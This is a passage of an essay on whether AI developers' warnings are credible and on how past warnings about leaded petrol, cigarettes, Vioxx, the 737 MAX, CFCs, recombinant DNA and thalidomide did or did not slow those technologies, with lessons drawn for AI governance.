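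If the suspicion were correct, it would lower the likelihood ratio. Suppose a developer would issue a warning 80 percent of the time if its technology were dangerous, and 60 percent of the time if it were safe, because warnings are good publicity. A warning should then raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of danger only from 2 to 2.6 percent. Suppose instead that the developer withholds a profitable model, which it would do 40 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 4 percent if it were safe. The estimate should then rise from 2 to 17 percent.

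Companies also have a financial reason to keep quiet. In an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei called the trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI a trap that makes restraint very hard. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone down their fears for the press. Some warnings also predate the products. In 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity."

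A request for regulation is weak evidence for or against a company's sincerity. A company that wanted to hold back smaller rivals would ask for a common rule, and so would one that was frightened but could not risk slowing down alone. The details of the request are more informative. The tests that Amodei proposes would apply only above a certain amount of computing power, so they would cover Anthropic and its largest competitors but spare most start-ups. That counts against the idea that the aim is to keep small companies out. But Amodei also says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so a sceptic can fairly reply that the leaders would give up very little. Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals do, is better evidence if kept, because those evaluators could contradict the company's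 claims about itself.

Motive matters most when outsiders can't check the claim. When Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had found old security flaws, the programmers who maintained the software could check the code for them. Nobody can do the same with an executive's estimate of a 10 or 25 percent chance of catastrophe, so listeners ask instead what the executive stands to gain.

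## Where did warnings fail to slow a commercial technology?

Leaded petrol, cigarettes, the painkiller rofecoxib and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner all stayed on sale after people who understood them warned that they were dangerous. In each case, the companies saw at least some of the evidence before the public did.

| Product | First credible warning | First lasting effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
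| Leaded petrol (US) | Scientists' letters, 1922 | Lead in petrol peaks, 1973 | 51 years |
| Cigarettes (US) | Two large studies of patients, 1950 | Cigarettes per adult peak, 1963 | 13 years |
| Rofecoxib (Vioxx) | Merck's VIGOR trial, 2000 | Withdrawal, 2004 | 4 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing's own simulator test, 2012 | Grounding, 2019 | 7 years |

### Leaded petrol

Petrol in the 1920s "knocked" in powerful engines, burning too suddenly and wasting energy. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped the knock. Kovarik (2005) notes in *Ethyl* that the team knew of other additives, some of them technically better, but a penny's worth of lead would treat a gallon. Midgley calculated in 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year.

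Scientists warned about leaded gasoline before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT warned GM directly. When the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, asked about the danger, Midgley replied that GM had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. One of the Service's directors opposed a government study. According to Rosner and Markowitz in *A 'Gift of God'?*, he thought a study might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk.

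Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. That year Irénée du Pont, whose company made the lead additive, told his technical director to treat the work "like a war order", because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors. GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. By August 1924, the contract let Ethyl Corporation, the joint venture that sold the additive, veto what the Bureau published.

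In October 1924, 49 people were working with the concentrated additive for leaded petrol at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey. Within days, five died and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines published reassuring results from its animal tests the day after the fifth death, but critics pointed out that it had ventilated the cages well and let no lead dust build up.

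Ethyl stopped selling tetraethyl lead on 5 May 1925, for a little over nine months. That date comes from the official committee report by Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*. Rosner and Markowitz instead date the halt to the end of the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May. If the report is right, Ethyl had already shown restraint when the conference began. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, considers the halt skilful public relations.

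The conference put the burden of proof on the additive's critics. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records that the Surgeon General admitted no federal law would let him act even if the additive proved harmful. Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised Ethyl, promised that the company would stop distribution at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but argued against discarding such a useful material "on the basis of opinions". The doctor who had treated the Bayway survivors proposed keeping the fuel off the market until it was shown not to be poisonous. Most of the public health officials present preferred Kehoe's rule.

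Nriagu explains that that rule suited the company because sales would continue while researchers looked for harm, chronic lead poisoning would take years to appear, and the industry would control most of the research. Ethyl's executives also told the conference that nothing else would work, but Kovarik found company memos that contradict them. GM had studied alcohol blends since 1916, and Standard Oil's blend of petrol and benzene was selling so well around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it with the leaded fuel.

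A committee of seven medical and scientific experts then had about seven months to decide. It compared 252 men, some of them drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol and the others men who had not, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. Such a short study would probably have found no harm even if the fuel was dangerous in the long run. The committee acknowledged this, warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to continue the research with public money. The government left the research to the industry instead. The official who had expected ordinary use to reveal the risk was wrong because hardly any independent researchers measured it for almost forty years. Learning from use, which Gans recommends for some AI harms, requires someone independent to measure the harm.

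The first effective challenge came from someone outside the field, Clair Patterson, a geochemist who kept finding lead contamination in his samples while trying to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he published evidence that people were carrying far more lead than was natural. But the main cause of the American decline in lead was the catalytic converter, which carmakers adopted to meet the deep cuts in other exhaust gases required by the Clean Air Act of 1970. Lead ruins converters. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, attribute the fall in lead largely to drivers replacing their old cars. GM, which recommended the converter, had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

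The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also limited lead on health grounds in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted that rule, argue in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) that it sped up the decline in lead and protected that decline in case someone invented a converter that could tolerate lead. Ethyl sued and at first won. In 1976 the full appeals court reversed the rule of 1925 by holding that the agency could act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm.

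Competition then helped to remove lead from petrol in the United States. When the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in 1981, many refiners defended them. Refiners had opposed such rules since the 1920s, as Loeb points out in *Leading the Charge*, but Newell and Rogers explain that several large ones had already paid for equipment to make petrol with less lead, so weaker limits would have helped their smaller rivals. The EPA tightened the rules instead. The average gallon had contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, but by 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams, and a ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) counts 117 countries that still used leaded petrol in 2002. The last, Algeria, stopped in July 2021.

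### Cigarettes

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a case-control study in the *British Medical Journal* that compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 similar men in hospital for other reasons. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported a similar link in American patients the same year. In 1953 they produced tumours in mice by painting the animals' skin with tobacco tar, and newspapers and magazines covered the result widely.

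Cigarette companies had reason to believe that smoking caused lung cancer. In February 1953 a chemist at R. J. Reynolds surveyed the research for his employer and concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm the link. That December the heads of the leading American companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to put health first and to pay for research, and told readers that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer.

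The research money went through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill persuaded the executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use research to amplify the views of sceptics. "Doubt is our product," a Brown & Williamson executive wrote of the strategy in a 1969 memo.

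As *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* describes, the companies also introduced filtered and low-tar brands. Worried smokers who might have quit could switch to these instead. Filter cigarettes grew from about 1 percent of the American market in 1950 to about half by 1960. Later evidence showed that smokers who switched compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more.

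The US Department of Agriculture's estimates of cigarettes smoked per adult show how little each warning achieved by itself:

| Warning | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse experiments and press coverage, 1953 | 3,886 (1952) | 3,546 (1954) | −9% |
| Surgeon General's report, January 1964 | 4,345 (1963) | 4,194 (1964) | −3% |
| Anti-smoking messages on television and radio, 1967–70 | 4,280 (1967) | 3,985 (1970) | −7% |

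By 1958 smoking had passed its 1952 level. It rose again in the two years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of a warning from the effects of changes in prices or incomes. The economist Kenneth Warner tried to do so in 1977. He estimated that a single event such as the 1964 report cut consumption by only 4 or 5 percent, and briefly, but that Americans would have smoked 20 to 30 percent more in 1975 without the whole campaign of publicity and policy.

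The anti-smoking messages on television and radio came from a 1967 ruling that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give time to the other side. In 1969 the cigarette companies offered to withdraw their broadcast advertisements together, and asked Congress for an exemption from competition law to do so. Congress banned the advertisements from January 1971. Most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared with them, and smoking rose slightly over the next two years.

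For decades tobacco companies paid for almost none of the harm smoking caused. Smokers had sued since 1954 and won very little, partly because juries thought they had chosen the risk. In the 1990s state governments, which had not chosen that risk, sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years, accepted limits on marketing and closed their joint research council. They raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost at once. The settlement also protected them from competition, because the states agreed to pass laws requiring companies outside it to set money aside for every cigarette they sold. By the time of the settlement, smoking per adult was 48 percent below its 1963 peak, after years of taxes, smoke-free rules and publicity.

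An official finding on the deception took even longer. The Justice Department sued the companies for racketeering in 1999, and Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that the corrective statements she ordered did not appear on prime-time television and in major newspapers until November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

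### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, belonged to a new class of painkillers meant to relieve arthritis without causing stomach ulcers. The first drug in the class, celecoxib (Celebrex), won American approval on 31 December 1998, and rofecoxib followed on 20 May 1999. Both manufacturers wanted proof that their drug was gentler on the stomach, because most patients could already get pain relief from cheap older drugs.

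Merck looked for that proof in the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage. The warning came from the same trial, in which about 0.5 percent of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1 percent on naproxen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the results by June 2000.

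VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks could mean that rofecoxib caused them or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. This was possible because naproxen affects blood clotting somewhat as aspirin does, but to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four heart attacks in five. Aspirin had prevented fewer than half in a large trial of American doctors. There were few enough heart attacks in VIGOR that chance could have exaggerated the difference, which was a good reason to run a trial designed to settle the question.

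Merck did not run one promptly, and doctors had incomplete evidence. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* disclosed that the VIGOR paper had left out three heart attacks among rofecoxib patients. Merck replied that the heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date for such events. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that in April 2001 Merck's own analysis of two trials in Alzheimer's patients found significantly more deaths on rofecoxib, and that the company neither published this nor gave it to the FDA in good time. The published paper on another Merck trial omitted some of the deaths. Its first author, quoted in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, said that the initial draft "was written at Merck" and that he had relied on the heart data the company showed him.

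The FDA could not then order a change to an approved drug's label and had to negotiate one. The heart warning was added to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, 22 months after the agency received the VIGOR trial results. The drug still earned Merck about $2.5 billion in 2003.

The evidence that ended sales came from a trial Merck was running for a different commercial purpose, to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. In September 2004 the trial showed more heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib than on placebo after 18 months of treatment. Because the comparison group took a placebo this time, naproxen could not explain the difference, and Merck withdrew the drug the same month.

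More than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies that number by the trial's 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients and gets a potential 1.3 million worldwide. That estimate is probably too high, because many patients took the drug for much less time than the people in the trial, but even a tenth of it would be 130,000 extra heart attacks or strokes.

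### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Within six weeks Boeing's board approved a quicker option, putting new engines on the 737.

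Boeing needed the 737 MAX to fly so much like older 737s that pilots would not need simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required that training. But the MAX's larger engines sat further forward and could push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the nose and the airflow. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly.

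The US House transportation committee's final report (September 2020) lists what people at Boeing knew. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2018 a senior manager at the factory urged his superiors to stop the production line because exhausted staff were making mistakes, and wrote that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane.

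The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and in a 2016 company survey 39 percent of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

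Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to handle the fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That winter the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, roughly one every three years. Only a few hundred of the planes were in service, so the estimate implied that another crash before the repair was unlikely. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 more people, for a total of 346. China grounded the plane the next day, and the United States did so on 13 March.

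The grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing about $20 billion. Simulator training for every MAX on order would have cost a fraction of that, so Boeing's decision can't be explained by the company bearing only a small share of the harm. Its managers acted as if the probability of disaster were negligible, and the people who had evidence to the contrary did not persuade them otherwise. Even a firm that is liable for nearly all the harm can ignore a warning that has been filtered out within its own organisation.

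### Why the warnings failed

These are four well-known failures out of many, so they can be used to compare why warnings fail but not to estimate how often they do. The European Environment Agency's "Late Lessons from Early Warnings" studies collect more examples.

*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of evidence to promote an agenda. Manufactured doubt explains much of the delay over petrol and cigarettes, where industries funded research for decades and could always call for more. It explains less of the rofecoxib case, because a single trial could test Merck's claim about naproxen. Boeing had no need to dispute the evidence publicly, because hardly anyone outside the company knew about it.

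The best explanation for the length of the intervals is that the harm was delayed or thinly spread. A doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib could expect fewer than one extra heart attack over a period as long as the VIGOR trial, among people already old enough to be at risk of one. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. Lead lowered the IQ of children with no other obvious symptoms by a few points. By contrast, everyone notices a plane crash, and investigators can usually find its cause.

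A lack of substitutes explains less than the companies claimed. Refiners already sold alternatives to lead in gasoline, and Vioxx patients could go back to naproxen. Who would profit from the substitute mattered more. Ethyl, which sold the lead additive, earned nothing from alcohol or benzene, whereas the makers of CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals, could sell the replacements themselves. Smokers had more trouble switching, because they were addicted and the safer-looking product on offer was another cigarette.

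Regulators depended on company evidence in three of the cases. The Bureau of Mines needed Ethyl's approval to publish, the FDA relied on Merck's trials, and the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers. Cigarettes had no such regulator until Congress gave the FDA authority over them in 2009.

Rofecoxib and the 737 MAX each had a main competitor that would have gained sales from a delay, which made their makers slow to act on early evidence. But competition also limited how long either company could put off acting, because customers could switch and the competitor gained from any fault that was exposed. In 2001, celecoxib's makers funded a trial that found larger rises in blood pressure on rofecoxib than on celecoxib. Once the evidence implicated one company's product, that company alone soon bore the loss.

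The cigarette companies competed over brands but acted together on health. None of them gained by publicising the danger, since a frightened smoker might quit, and they had an informal understanding not to do biological research on smoking in their own laboratories. The makers of leaded petrol first raced to produce it, as du Pont's "war order" shows, then defended it jointly once GM, DuPont and Standard Oil shared the profits. In both industries the pressure to change had to come from outside, through courts, taxes, independent scientists or, for petrol, the new catalytic converter, which lead destroyed.

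If the FDA had required a placebo-controlled heart trial of both new painkillers, or the FAA had required simulator training for every airliner with new engines, neither Merck nor Boeing would have fallen behind competitors by being careful. The tobacco companies already had a common rule, but it required them to stay silent. An agreement among AI developers to slow down could therefore ease the kind of pressure Boeing was under, but if it also let them decide together which dangers to disclose, it would remove each developer's incentive to expose faults in its rivals' products.

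## Where did warnings slow or stop a technology?

Warnings about ozone-destroying chemicals, gene splicing and the sedative thalidomide took effect sooner than most of those about lead and cigarettes.

| Technology | First credible warning | First lasting effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in American spray cans | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | Federal ban, 1978 | 4 years |
| CFCs in all uses | The same paper | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
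| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' concerns at a conference, 1973 | Voluntary halt, 1974 | About 1 year |
| Thalidomide (US) | A government reviewer's objections, 1960 | Approval withheld, 1960 | None |

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), like leaded petrol, came out of General Motors' laboratories in the 1920s. They were cheap and nontoxic, and by the 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity.

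In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that almost all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. They published this warning before anyone had observed any loss of ozone.

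*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes DuPont's response. The company promised to stop producing CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", much as Ethyl's adviser had promised in 1925. It helped pay for academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman said the industries that depended on CFCs were worth $8 billion a year and provided 200,000 jobs.

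In 1975 Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer, announced that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans. Other large consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and the federal government banned most of them in 1978. Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress began with uses that had readily available substitutes. Consumers could buy a different deodorant at little cost, so a theoretical argument was enough to make them switch.

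The effect on total production did not last. European governments let their companies keep selling CFCs for sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that US manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from well over 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

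In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, though it gave no date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

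### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont's own explanation was that it followed the science. In a 1986 statement, it said it had thought there was time to wait for research because ozone loss would be gradual and world production was not growing. Both assumptions then failed. No model had predicted how fast the Antarctic ozone hole would appear or how large it would be. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists began calculating the effects of growing production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

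The timing in 1988 also supports this explanation. On 4 March DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month an expert panel, which included a DuPont scientist, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Less than a week later, DuPont's management decided to end production. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

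Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had less need to discuss them by then, because it had already turned towards substitutes in 1986. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that price while CFCs were available. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Only a worldwide limit on CFCs could create a market for them. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the existing CFC market at $2.7 billion a year.

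DuPont also had reason to fear a rule that bound only American companies. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the government for failing to regulate CFCs and won a settlement that required a decision on regulation. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Reagan administration knew American producers would be at a disadvantage without a treaty.

DuPont most plausibly changed its position in 1986 because the ozone hole and the lawsuit made some limit likely, and the profit from substitutes gave it a reason to prefer a worldwide limit to a fight. Profit alone does not explain the timing, because CFCs were already earning little in 1980, when the government proposed wider limits and DuPont helped to organise the opposition. Nor does science alone explain the change, since researchers were still arguing about what had caused the hole. Expiring patents,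 which some observers have suggested as the motive, are an unlikely explanation because Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s.

The profits were smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, which also damaged ozone.

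### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the teacher of a summer course Mertz attended feared the bacteria could become dangerous to the public, and Mertz never did the experiment.

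In 1973 other researchers showed that bacteria could copy animal genes, and scientists at a conference that summer warned of the risks. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking laboratories everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all complied.

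About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and reporters, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. The scientists had very little data on the danger. They agreed, over some loud objections, that the research should go ahead under strict precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them substantially in 1979.

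There was hardly any commercial competition when the halt began, and no company sold anything made by gene splicing. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months into the halt, and Genentech, which set out to commercialise it, was founded only in 1976. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who eventually held the patents, had both signed the letter asking for the halt. Scientists competed for credit, so they gave something up by stopping, but a few months' delay would not lose anyone a market.

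Merck, General Electric and Searle were already interested enough to send scientists to Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Within a few years laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and Yi reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the process. So the field had accepted a complete halt in 1974 but had trouble keeping to milder restrictions once a valuable product was at stake.

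Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says the Asilomar meeting succeeded because scientists raised the danger themselves, before opposing camps had formed. He doubts a similar meeting could settle newer disputes, partly because economic self-interest now plays a larger role. He also says the overwhelming view today is that the recombinant DNA experiments were never dangerous. Scientists have done hundreds of millions of them without any documented harm to public health.

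The halt was therefore probably a false alarm, but it did little harm, delaying some experiments by about seven months. Local rules may even have helped the industry in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city passed strict ordinances on gene splicing, and *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) argues that the biotechnology company Biogen built its pilot plant there because the rules were clear and stable. Harvard and MIT may also have drawn Biogen to Cambridge, so this is weak evidence that strict rules attract companies.

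### Thalidomide in the United States

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the 1950s as a sedative that seemed almost impossible to overdose on. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It was on sale in more than 40 countries. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States.

The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann explains that Kelsey thought the evidence read more like testimonials than proper clinical trials. She also wanted data on long-term use, since people would take a sedative repeatedly. She returned the application as incomplete before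 the 60 days were up.

Merrell complained to Kelsey's superior and threatened to go to the head of the agency, but her colleagues supported her. In early 1961 she read in a British medical journal that thalidomide might damage nerves. During the war she had studied how drugs pass from mother to fetus, so she asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with severely shortened or missing limbs. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

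Thalidomide caused an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide and an unknown number of stillbirths. The United States had about 17 cases of the limb defect. In about seven, the parents had brought the drug from abroad. The other ten came from Merrell's supposed trial, in which more than 1,000 doctors gave the drug to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. The approval rule did little to stop a company from distributing an unapproved drug as research.

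Kelsey first refused the application before she knew about the birth defects. She could do so because Merrell had not shown the drug to be safe. The burden of proving a drug's safety had moved to the seller in 1938, after a medicine made with a relative of antifreeze killed more than 100 people. At the 1925 conference on leaded petrol, by contrast, most of the public health officials had put the burden of proof on the fuel's critics.

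The 1962 law extended that burden by requiring sellers to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. It also gave the FDA more control over trials and ended automatic approval, and its rules applied to every company. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high drug prices and had introduced a bill that industry and doctors' groups opposed. In July 1962 his staff gave the thalidomide story to the *Washington Post*, and President Kennedy signed the law that October.

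### Why the record is misleading

Counting the recorded successes and failures can understate how often warnings work, because people remember disasters better than technologies that never arrived. Suppose that 100 technologies attract credible warnings and half of them slow down. If historians write about 80 percent of the ones that carried on and 20 percent of the ones that slowed, they will record 40 failures and 10 successes. Warnings would then seem to fail 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

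In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that unbuilt technologies tend to be overlooked, and that people who do notice one often assume it would never have worked. His examples include radiological weapons, weather control in war, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. His preliminary list has about 160 candidates, many of which still need checking.

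A search for cases of restraint has the opposite bias, because it can pick up projects that failed for reasons other than danger. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also very expensive. Maas accepts that fear of a technology is often hard to separate from doubts about its value.

Successful caution can also hide the evidence that it was needed. We know that Kelsey was right because thalidomide caused birth defects in countries that sold it. If every country had refused it, nobody would have seen those defects, and critics might now cite it as a safe sedative that regulators needlessly kept from patients.

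### Valuable technologies that people left alone

The research group AI Impacts has looked for what it calls resisted technological temptations. These are cases where somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
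|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (here, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards expect blame for harm but little credit for benefits |

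The figures are rough. AI Impacts' own summary of the project, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, says that infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner and saved "many thousands" of lives, which suggests a much lower number than the list does. The list also includes CFCs, but only among the cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts argues that slowing AI would not be a radical step, because the world already leaves many valuable technologies undeveloped or develops them slowly. Her examples include human cloning, genetically modified food and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She says the FDA banned human trials of that vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander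 Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people commonly think.

These examples refute the claim that every profitable technology is inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about companies in a race. The main doubt, which AI Impacts acknowledges in its summary, is that it's unclear who could have captured the value. Geoengineering might save the world trillions of dollars, but no company could charge for that benefit. A vaccine maker would not have earned much more by finishing two months earlier. AI developers, by contrast, can charge for what they build and lose customers to rivals if they wait. Human cloning supports Grace's argument better, because countries have mostly avoided it without an explicit agreement, although it might have made them more competitive.

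*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that past bans often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful before it becomes dangerous enough to stop. Maas likewise thinks restraint was easier when a project was far from earning money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. The first two conditions hardly apply to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial help for poorer countries. But the consensus was incomplete when governments signed, so substitutes probably mattered more than that list suggests.

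### How often are warnings false alarms?

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published the first volume of "Late lessons from early warnings", with 14 case studies of hazards and 12 lessons for policymakers. In every case people had acted too late or not at all. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

The second volume, published in 2013, tried to fill the gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the danger was not real. Four cases passed:

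- Swine flu, against which the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population in 1976
- Saccharin, a sweetener that had to carry a cancer warning in the United States from 1977
- Food irradiation, which kills germs but which the FDA was reluctant to allow
- Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease that led the government to have more corn planted in 1971

In about a third of the 88 cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. The rest were ruled out for other reasons. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was ruled out because no government acted on it, although many British parents refused the vaccine.

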